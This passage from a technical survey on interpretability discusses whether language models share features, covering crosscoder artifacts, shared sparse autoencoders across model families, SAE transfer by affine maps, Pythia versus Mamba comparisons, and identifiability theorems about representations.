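Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model and 0.4 to the base model whenever it is active. With its strength fixed at 1 and $\lambda = 1$, keeping the base direction at length 0.4 adds 0.4 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the reconstruction error, so training drops it. The correct score is 0.8, but the crosscoder gives 1.

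The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one common feature with two entries, one for each model. If both entries fire with strength $f$ on the same tokens, their penalties add up to $f\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$, the same as the penalty for a single shared entry, so the loss does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features with a cosine of 1.

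They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both problems. For a supposedly chat-only feature, the test finds the multiple of the feature's contribution that best predicts the base model's activations, then divides it by the best multiple for the chat model. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4, the feature's true relative size. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which problem occurred, because a shrunken feature ends up in the error and a decoupled one in the reconstruction.

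Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the crosscoder with the sparsity penalty failed this test. Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths across a batch. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of a direction, and splitting a common feature uses up two of the limited places. With BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed.

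They also tested whether the chat-only features affect the model's behaviour. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$, added either the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring half to the base model's activations, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the sparsity penalty, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other.

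Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to be polysemantic and to fire often, which makes them hard to interpret. Counting these features is therefore not a reliable way to count real differences between models.

Latent scaling can't be used directly on models trained from different seeds. It searches for the chat model's feature direction in the base model's activations, which makes sense only because fine-tuning mostly preserves the coordinates. For separately trained models, one could instead test whether the feature's activation strength predicts changes along *any* direction in the other model's activations.

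### Features that falsely look shared

Joint training can also exaggerate agreement. A crosscoder computes one activation strength per feature for both models, so a shared feature fires on the same tokens in both by construction. Suppose model A has a feature for French and model B has only one for accented letters. A single dictionary entry could combine A's French direction with B's accent direction. It would fit B badly on unaccented French words, but its decoder vectors could still be long in both models, so it would count as shared. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only features and left the shared ones mostly unexplored, so their remedy doesn't solve this problem.

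A better test lets each model compute its own strengths and then checks whether they agree. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, do this with four base models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They trained on 3.9 million text positions from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with activations from about 85% of the way through each model:

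1. An aligner finds short spans of text that begin and end at token boundaries in all four models, because one tokenizer may keep `1989` whole while another splits it. It takes each model's activation at the end of the span.
2. Each model's own encoder computes a strength for each of 32,768 dictionary entries.
3. The method scales each model's list of strengths to the same length, adds the four lists, and selects the 128 entries with the highest totals. All four models use these entries, but each keeps its own strengths for them.
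4. Each model's decoder rebuilds its activation from its own strengths and, after a correction for scale, from those of every other model. Training penalises both kinds of error.
5. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the 128 entries alone, so that each model learns to use the dictionary without the others.

When each model selected its own entries on new text, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. Ognev and colleagues summarise this as retaining 96.6% of the separate SAEs' explained variance. The shared dictionary leaves 19.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 16.9%, which is about a sixth more, but this is still a small loss for a dictionary that serves four model families. A crosscoder on the same models explained only 57.4%, mostly because it did badly on Gemma,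 whose activations are on a very different scale.

All four models independently selected the same 59 of 128 entries on an average token, when about 3 would be expected by chance. These common entries alone gave an explained variance of 0.725. The strengths agreed as well:

| Features compared | Median activation correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs on different models, best match | 0.45 |
| Separate SAEs on one model with different SAE seeds, best match | 0.77 |
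| Shared dictionary, each model selecting alone | 0.79 |
| Shared dictionary, models selecting together | 0.90 |

Joint selection can inflate agreement, here from 0.79 to 0.90. The control with two SAE seeds used only one pair of SAEs, on Qwen3, but it allows a rough comparison with Wang and colleagues. Their correlations fell only from 0.81 to 0.76 when they changed the model seed, whereas agreement here fell from 0.77 to 0.45 with a change of model family. Changing the model family therefore seems to reduce agreement far more than changing the seed.

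### Did training create the agreement?

The value of 0.79 is higher than the control partly because the training rewards agreement. Ognev and colleagues measured this effect in an earlier version of the experiment by removing the penalty for errors in rebuilding one model's activations from another's feature strengths. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the explained variance of these cross-model reconstructions fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Each model still rebuilt its own activations about as well as before.

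Good reconstruction therefore can't show that a dictionary's features are shared, because a dictionary whose features barely translate between models reconstructs just as well. But the experiment also shows that adding a penalty to encourage shared features has almost no effect on reconstruction. If the models had little in common, the penalty should have forced a compromise that made each model's own reconstruction noticeably worse.

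Transfer to a new model is a stronger test. Ognev and colleagues trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and then fitted an encoder and a decoder for a fourth. Using only entries from the frozen dictionary, they explained on average 98% as much of the fourth model's variance as its own SAE did with the same training budget. The fourth model's activations correlated with those of the original models as strongly as if it had been included in training from the start.

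Only the existing models' encoders and decoders are frozen, which fixes when each feature fires. Training still learns all 32,768 encoder directions and all 32,768 decoder directions for the new model. If this succeeds, the new model's activations contain directions from which one can read roughly when the existing features fire. By our definition, that is good evidence that the new model represents the same properties. It doesn't show that an SAE trained on the new model alone would find these features, or that they have the same arrangement there. As with ordinary SAEs, a model with random weights would be a useful control.

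There were few signs of features that only one model has. In a sample of 20,000 positions, 1,397 features seemed to belong to a single model, but only 305 of these still did with 100,000 positions. The researchers then checked the 66 most doubtful model-specific features in the larger sample without limiting each model to 128 entries. Only 24 of them, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model. This doesn't rule out model-specific features that the dictionary never learned, and its training does little to favor learning them.

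The models may also use the same feature differently. A score for each feature's effect on the output had a mean correlation of 0.48 between models, so Ognev and colleagues claim only partial functional agreement.

### Mapping the models into a common space first

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first learn a common space with 3,072 dimensions, then train one ordinary SAE in it. A model's activation enters the space through a fixed normalisation, a linear adapter specific to that model, and a small nonlinear network shared by all models. A similar sequence maps it back. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, pulls together vectors for the same text, and pushes apart vectors for different texts.

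The source models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, with activations from the middle layer. The training corpus had about 119,000 documents, mostly web text with some instructions, code and mathematics. OLMo-2-7B was added later, and the SAE was not trained on its activations. Only the pair of adapters for OLMo-2-7B was trained at that stage, on 100,000 text positions.

On matched inputs, the 32 active features of two models had an average Jaccard overlap (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one set) between 0.591 and 0.614. Two sets of 32 with 24 features in common have an overlap of $24/40 = 0.6$, so about three quarters of the active features were the same. Pairs that included OLMo had similar overlaps, from 0.602 to 0.613.

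These figures are weaker evidence about features than they seem. The training already places the same text from different models at nearly the same point, so almost any dictionary would activate similar entries for both. Kim and colleagues compare the overlap with that expected from random sets of features, about 0.001. An SAE with random directions would be a much better baseline, because it would show how much of the overlap comes from the common space alone.

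Kim and colleagues also compared individual features by the inputs that activate them most strongly in each model. Among 590 "candidate features", the median overlap was 0.569, and a tenth had an overlap above 0.778. But the 590 are 1.8% of the dictionary's 32,768 features, and Kim and colleagues don't explain how they chose them, so the median may not be typical of the whole dictionary. The two features they present, for cardinal numbers (0.85) and nationalities (0.82), come from the high-overlap group, as they acknowledge.

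The shared SAE also preserved the models' predictions less well than separate SAEs did. Replacing the original activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, between 2.3 and 5.7 times as much as with the model's own SAE. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 94 to 99% of the utility of separate ones, but they measure this relative to replacing the activation with zeros. Doing that raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so almost any reasonable reconstruction would get a high percentage.

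The choice of models matters even more. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama and each of nine candidates, and tested whether it could pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for four models and less than 5% of the time for the other five, which they excluded. Their results therefore apply to models already known to align well. A model that fails this test may still have similar features, though. Gemma-3-4B failed, but the smaller Gemma-3-1B worked in the shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, who used a different layer and method.

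### Moving an existing SAE with an affine map

A simpler approach is to train an SAE on one model and carry it over to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, do this for pairs of different sizes from the same family: Pythia-70m and 160m, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They fit one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) in each direction:

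$$h_A \mapsto h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow,\qquad h_B \mapsto h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

Training minimises the error of both maps, plus a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back doesn't return the original. To use A's SAE on B, one maps B's activation down, applies the SAE, and maps the result back up. Since the maps are affine, this is the same as giving B a new SAE with encoder matrix $P_\downarrow W_e$, decoder matrix $W_d P_\uparrow$, and adjusted offsets.

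When Chen and colleagues passed activations from the first half of GPT-2 small into the second half of GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08. The two models have losses of 3.07 and 2.77 on their own, so the combination was about as good as the smaller model. SAEs transferred from the smaller model to the larger one were better than random but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model, partly because a map from a narrower model can reach only some of the wider model's dimensions. Models that differ only in their seed have the same width, so they would not have this problem. Starting from a transferred SAE still reduced the computation needed to train a good SAE on Pythia-160m by 30 to 50%.

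Chen and colleagues also looked at which features transfer well. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, and called a feature structural if it fired on every version of a sentence and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and a feature for food would be semantic. They used attribution similarity to compare each GPT-2 small feature with its transferred copy in GPT-2 medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

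They suggest that the larger model may use its extra dimensions for more specific meanings. Another possible explanation is that the map minimises average error, which rare features barely affect. Their steering results fit this explanation. Directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to transfer better for more common ones.

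Features with unusual roles mostly kept those roles after the transfer. Two features in GPT-2 small that resemble the confidence-changing neurons described earlier kept their characteristic properties. A feature that switches off an attention head also did so in GPT-2 medium, but there it switched on another head as well, and Chen and colleagues can't explain why.

### Why an affine map is a weaker standard than a rotation

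An affine map can change the angles between features, so it can align two models' features when no rotation can. If B had base64 and hexadecimal at right angles, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), no rotation could bring A's directions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), onto both, but a linear map that leaves (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (−0.75, 1.25) would match them exactly.

With only two features in two dimensions, this match provides no evidence, because a linear map can fit them regardless, just as it can fit any activations when there are too few tokens. A third feature would test the map, because the first two already determine where the map sends it. In 512 dimensions, a test needs more than 512 features. An affine map on 512 dimensions has 262,656 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation.

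Jointly trained dictionaries require even less similarity in how the models arrange their features. Crosscoders and SharedSAE learn a separate decoder direction for each feature in each model, and the common space of Kim and colleagues allows nonlinear maps. Ognev and colleagues afterwards compared the arrangements of the features that all four models use. The RSA score was 0.31, compared with 0.00 for shuffled pairs, so the arrangements are somewhat similar but may differ considerably.

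The two standards would be easy to compare on models that differ only in their seed, because their widths and tokenizers are the same. One could fit a rotation and an affine map between two of the Pythia models from van der Wal and colleagues, transfer the same SAE with each, and measure how well individual features match on new text. If the affine map did much better, the models would probably share many features but arrange them at different angles to one another.

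## Do shared features come from the data, the training objective or the architecture?

Models that differ only in their seed have the same training data, objective and architecture, so any of the three could be the reason they share features. To separate these causes, we have to change one at a time and see how much agreement remains. Researchers have done this fairly well for the architecture and only indirectly for the data. For the objective, the main evidence is a mathematical argument.

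### Features in a scrambled model

The simplest explanation for shared features is that they come from the text itself. An SAE might find a feature for DNA because DNA looks unusual, whatever the model does with it. To test this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in model A and trained a new SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys the structure the model had learned.

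The new dictionary had many features that fire on a single token, such as `span`, `file`, `nature` or the full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them in a way that made much sense. They conclude that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

It makes sense that single-token features survive, because the scrambled model still turns each token into its own vector and random matrices map different vectors to different outputs. A common token therefore probably ends up with a direction that an SAE can find. The same should happen in a second scrambled model, so two networks that have learned nothing could both have features for `nature` whose activations are highly correlated.

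The result is less certain for the other features, because the researchers judged them by inspection and don't report how many there were of each kind. But the result agrees with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that most stable features disappeared when they gave GPT-2 random weights. A useful next step would be to match the features of two scrambled models against each other. This would measure how much agreement the text and the tokenizer produce without any learning, which would give a baseline for the correlations between trained models.

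### The text used to train the SAE

The text used to train an SAE also affects which features it finds in a model. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong post, compares SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small with different texts. Each SAE has 12,288 features, and a feature counts as matched if its decoder direction is close enough to one in the other SAE.

| Training text of the two SAEs | Features matched |
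|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText for both, different SAE seeds | 55% |
| TinyStories for both, different SAE seeds | 56% |

TinyStories is a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and the others are broad collections of mostly web text. Changing the text reduced the overlap far more than changing the seed did. The list of training runs suggests that the SAEs trained on different texts shared a seed, which would, if anything, raise their overlap.

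The figures for TinyStories are low because its training text lacks many topics. GPT-2 was trained on a great deal of web text and may well detect base64, but an SAE trained on children's stories will not find a base64 feature because none of its training examples contain base64. Missing topics are a less convincing explanation for the 29% between the Pile and RedPajama, which cover many of the same topics. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and SAEs tend to use them for whatever is common in their training text, so even a moderate change in the mixture could change which features they find.

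The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from one layer of one small model, and because several features can share a match, which inflates the overlap. Still, they suggest that comparisons between two language models should use SAEs trained on the same kind of text. Otherwise, the SAEs could learn mostly different features even if the models were identical.

This experiment changes only the SAE's training text, and GPT-2 stays the same. To test whether a model's training data determines its features, one would train two models of the same design on different texts, then train an SAE for each model on the same text.

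### A transformer and a Mamba model

Wang and colleagues changed the architecture while keeping the data the same. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a state space model that has the same tokenizer and was also trained on the Pile. A transformer's attention layers can read from every earlier token, whereas Mamba keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Mamba has no attention heads and nothing that corresponds closely to MLP neurons.

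They used the same measure as for two Pythia models, the highest activation correlation between a Pythia feature and any feature in any layer of the other model. As a lower baseline, they replaced Mamba's SAEs with random ones that had the same number of features and the same sparsity. The comparisons with a second Pythia model and with a second set of SAEs on the same model serve as upper baselines. The averages of 0.76 and 0.81 given earlier for these come from the preprint by Wang and colleagues, which used text from OpenWebText. The published version mainly uses SlimPajama, another large collection, and adds several variations:

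| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Computer code as the text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The random baseline averaged less than 0.2. Replacing the second Pythia model with Mamba lowered the average by 0.03 to 0.06 in every setting, much less than the 0.19 drop caused by the SAEs' own inconsistency in the main comparison.

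More than 55% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. For over 60% of the features, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the second Pythia model. Matches also tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 would most often match one near layer 6 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons matched much less well, with an average correlation of 0.29.

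The small drop in similarity from changing the architecture is hard to interpret for two reasons. Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia model, so it has twice as many candidate features, which gives it a slight advantage. The average also depends on the mix of features. When matching from Mamba to Pythia instead, it was 0.74, higher than the 0.72 between the two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more low-level features, which match more easily. The higher average doesn't mean that Mamba resembles Pythia more than another Pythia model does.

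The matches above 0.95 probably include many single-token features, as with the two Pythia models. Comparing scrambled models would again help, because an SAE trained on a scrambled Mamba model would probably have features for particular tokens, while the random SAEs in the lower baseline have none.

A third architecture, RWKV, which combines elements of transformers and recurrent networks, matched less well. The average correlation was 0.61 from Pythia to RWKV-169M and 0.49 in reverse. Without a second RWKV model as a control, it isn't clear whether RWKV has different features or just less consistent SAEs. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify any feature that belongs to only one architecture, because complex features can have low correlations even when they share a theme.

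In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues compared four transformers with different training data and tokenizers. SAEs trained separately on these models agreed far less than two SAEs trained on the same model. In the Mamba comparison, which kept the data and tokenizer fixed, replacing the transformer reduced agreement far less. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but together they suggest that the training data and tokenizer matter more than whether the model is a transformer. The base64 neuron in the SoLU models is consistent with this, since it still appeared despite a change of activation function.

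We can't rule out that the shared features come partly from architectural elements that all these models have in common. For instance, Mamba and Pythia both have a residual stream with 768 dimensions, and both end by assigning a score to every token in the same vocabulary.

### The same circuit built from different parts

Wang and colleagues also compared the induction circuit. If a text contains `Harry Potter` and later `Harry` again, this circuit tends to make a language model predict `Potter`. In transformers, it mainly uses two attention heads. The first copies information about `Harry` to the position of `Potter`. When `Harry` appears again, the second uses this information to find the earlier `Potter` and raise its logit.

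Mamba does this without attention heads. To find out how, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on a normal text and on a version in which another token replaced `Potter`, then copied the value of one component from the second run into the first. If the logit of `Potter` fell sharply, that component carried the relevant information.

Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the logit by 8 to 10, while replacing it in layer 20 lowered it by at most 2. Replacing it in most other layers had little effect. Within layer 17, almost all the information entered the state one token *after* `Potter`. By then, a small convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, had combined `Harry` and `Potter` into a single entry. The state carried this entry forward until `Harry` appeared again.

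Both models therefore store a pair of neighbouring tokens and retrieve the second when the first recurs. It isn't clear why Mamba waits one extra token before storing the pair, since it could do so at `Potter`. The researchers saw the same delay in an early study of another task.

This is good evidence that different architectures can learn the same algorithm, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative. Text often repeats, so any model that can carry information forward would benefit from some form of induction. Induction is therefore an easy case for universality, for much the same reason as base64.

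### Equal predictions determine the last layer

There is also a mathematical reason why models with the same objective might end up alike. Let $f(x)$ be the final vector that a language model computes after reading the text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the vector for token $y$ in its output matrix. The probability that $y$ comes next is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

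Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two models of this form always give the same probabilities, a linear map relates their final vectors. We can write the second model with a prime. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens $y$ and $z$. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is $(g(y)-g(z))\cdot f(x)$. The models agree on this ratio, so $(g(y)-g(z))\cdot f(x)=(g'(y)-g'(z))\cdot f'(x)$.
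2. Repeat this for $M$ pairs of tokens, where $M$ is the length of the final vector. With the differences between token vectors as the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$, the equations become $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$.
3. If both matrices are invertible, then $f'(x)=Af(x)$ with $A=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top$.

The matrix $A$ depends only on the token vectors, so the same map works for every text.

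The theorem requires the two models' predictions to be exactly equal for every text and token, and their final vectors to have the same number of dimensions. The token vectors must also be varied enough for $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, which takes at least $M+1$ tokens. Language models can easily satisfy this last condition. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. A later result by Marconato and colleagues relaxes the condition on token vectors and allows a weaker kind of equivalence.

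The proof doesn't depend on how the model computes $f(x)$. If a transformer and a Mamba model both learned the true probabilities of the next token perfectly, their final vectors would be the same up to a linear map (assuming equal widths and sufficiently varied token vectors). The objective and the data would then be enough to produce the agreement, regardless of the rest of the architecture.

### What a linear map leaves open

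Like the affine maps that Chen and colleagues used to transfer SAEs, the linear map in the theorem need not be a rotation. Suppose two models have two-dimensional final vectors and only three tokens:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for `the` | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Vector for `Y2` | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Vector for `9F` | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Final vector in base64 text | (4, 0) | (2, −2) |
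| Final vector in hexadecimal text | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Both models give `Y2` a logit of 4 in base64 text and `9F` a logit of 4 in hexadecimal text, and in each case they give every other token 0. Their predictions are identical, but the final vectors for the two kinds of text are 90° apart in model 1 and 135° apart in model 2, so no rotation could align the two models' vectors.

Normalisation can remove this freedom. In a transformer that ends with RMSNorm, all final vectors have the same length if we fold the learned gains into the output matrix. A linear map that preserves the lengths of a sufficiently varied set of vectors must be a rotation. If two such models make exactly the same predictions, their last layers should therefore differ only by a rotation, under which the residual stream is already symmetric.

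Even then, the theorem doesn't identify any particular features. If model 1's final vector is a sum of features, $\sum_i s_i d_i$, then model 2's is $\sum_i s_i A d_i$, so every feature in one model has a counterpart in the other with the same strength. This is universality in a strong sense, but it holds for *any* set of directions in which we write the vectors, including random ones. An SAE learns one such set, and the sets learned for the two models may not correspond, because $A$ changes the lengths of the directions and therefore how much each feature affects the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty.

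The theorem also covers only the last layer. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using SVCCA, and found that the last layer was much more similar between models than three earlier layers were. They expected this, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the models' widths differ. Lan and colleagues found the highest scores in the middle layers, but they compared the directions of selected SAE features rather than whole activations. Most of the SAE results discussed here come from layers before the last, where proving an equivalent theorem is still an open problem.

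### Nearly equal predictions may not be enough

Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence even when no linear map relates their final vectors.

Their construction starts with a model whose token vectors all have the same length, $\rho$. Each final vector points closest to the vector of the token that the model predicts. In a second model, the token vectors are reassigned to different tokens and the final vectors are moved to match, so each text still leads to the same top prediction. The two models differ in which wrong tokens they rank second and third. As $\rho$ grows, both give nearly all the probability to the top token, so this difference stops affecting the KL divergence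 between them. In their simulation, increasing $\rho$ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation between the two models' final vectors never exceeded 0.001.

The proof fails at its first step, which requires models to agree on the ratio between the probabilities of *any* two tokens. If one model gives `banana` a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the logarithms differ by 6.9, but this adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. Training therefore does little to make models agree about unlikely tokens, as with the side effects of the two PLOS ONE features.

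Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in trained networks, using image classifiers for the ten categories of CIFAR-10. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. This shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but it doesn't test the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. These networks also had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, which makes the order of the clusters matter much more than it would in a language model with hundreds of dimensions.

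If the models' *log-probabilities* are close enough, including those of unlikely tokens, their representations must be similar. The bound is informative only when the distance between the models is below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.00065 for $M = 768$ dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for it to apply. In experiments on artificial data, widening the networks from 16 to 256 neurons made both their predictions and their representations more similar. Roeder and colleagues likewise found that representations became more linearly similar with longer training, more data and larger networks.

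Identifiability theory is at best suggestive for Pythia models trained from different seeds. These models agree only moderately on multiple-choice questions, so they are far from meeting the theory's condition of equal predictions. The theory gives a reason to expect more agreement as models approach the true distribution, but we can't use it to estimate how much to expect from the models we have.

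### Seeds can choose different solutions

In some tasks, the same data, objective and architecture still produce different features. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements of a set into a third. A simple example is clock arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 6, where sums wrap around after 6, so 3 + 5 = 1.

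A network can solve this by placing each number on a circle. It gives the number $a$ the angle $2\pi ka/7$, adds the angles of the two inputs, and scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/7)$. This score is highest when $c$ is correct, and it works for every frequency $k$ from 1 to 6. For 3 + 5, the scores are:

| Answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
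| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=3$ | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Both frequencies give the correct answer, 1. But the features' activations, $\cos(2\pi a/7)$ and $\cos(6\pi a/7)$, have a correlation of exactly 0 over the seven numbers, so someone who compared the two networks feature by feature would conclude that they had nothing in common.

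Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned solutions from one mathematical family, of which these circles are the simplest members. The members a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied with the seed. They describe this as mixed evidence for universality. Networks trained on such a task use the same method, but not necessarily the same features.

This is also a natural example of the construction by Nielsen and colleagues. Multiplying every number by 3 and wrapping around turns the first circle into the second, so the two solutions differ by a reordering of the token vectors. If we multiply the scores by 30 to get logits, each solution gives the correct answer a probability above 99.99%. Their predictions are nearly identical, although no linear map relates the two circles.

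A shared task is therefore not enough to guarantee shared features. It is less clear how often language models learn different features from the same task. Clock arithmetic has a special symmetry that makes the frequencies equally good, whereas no reordering of the tokens would leave English unchanged. A base64 feature has no equally useful substitute. But a model with limited capacity can learn only some of the many rare features that each reduce the loss by about the same small amount, and the seed could easily determine which ones it learns. If so, the most useful features should be nearly universal, and the marginal ones should vary between seeds.

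### Do different kinds of models converge?

The broadest claim about the causes of agreement is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. They argue that as models improve, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world behind the data, even if the models differ in architecture, objective and whether they learn from images or text. Their main evidence is that better language models agree more with vision models about which items are similar, when the vision model processes a photograph and the language model its caption. They suggest that few representations work well for many tasks, and that larger networks are better at finding them. The highest agreement score was still only about 0.16 out of 1. In the most important criticism, Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores, which removed most of the trend in those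 that compare whole spaces but left the agreement about nearest neighbours almost unchanged. This supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other. Models can agree on this without having the same features. For example, two models could both place photographs of beaches close together, one because it has a feature for sand and the other because it has one for waves.
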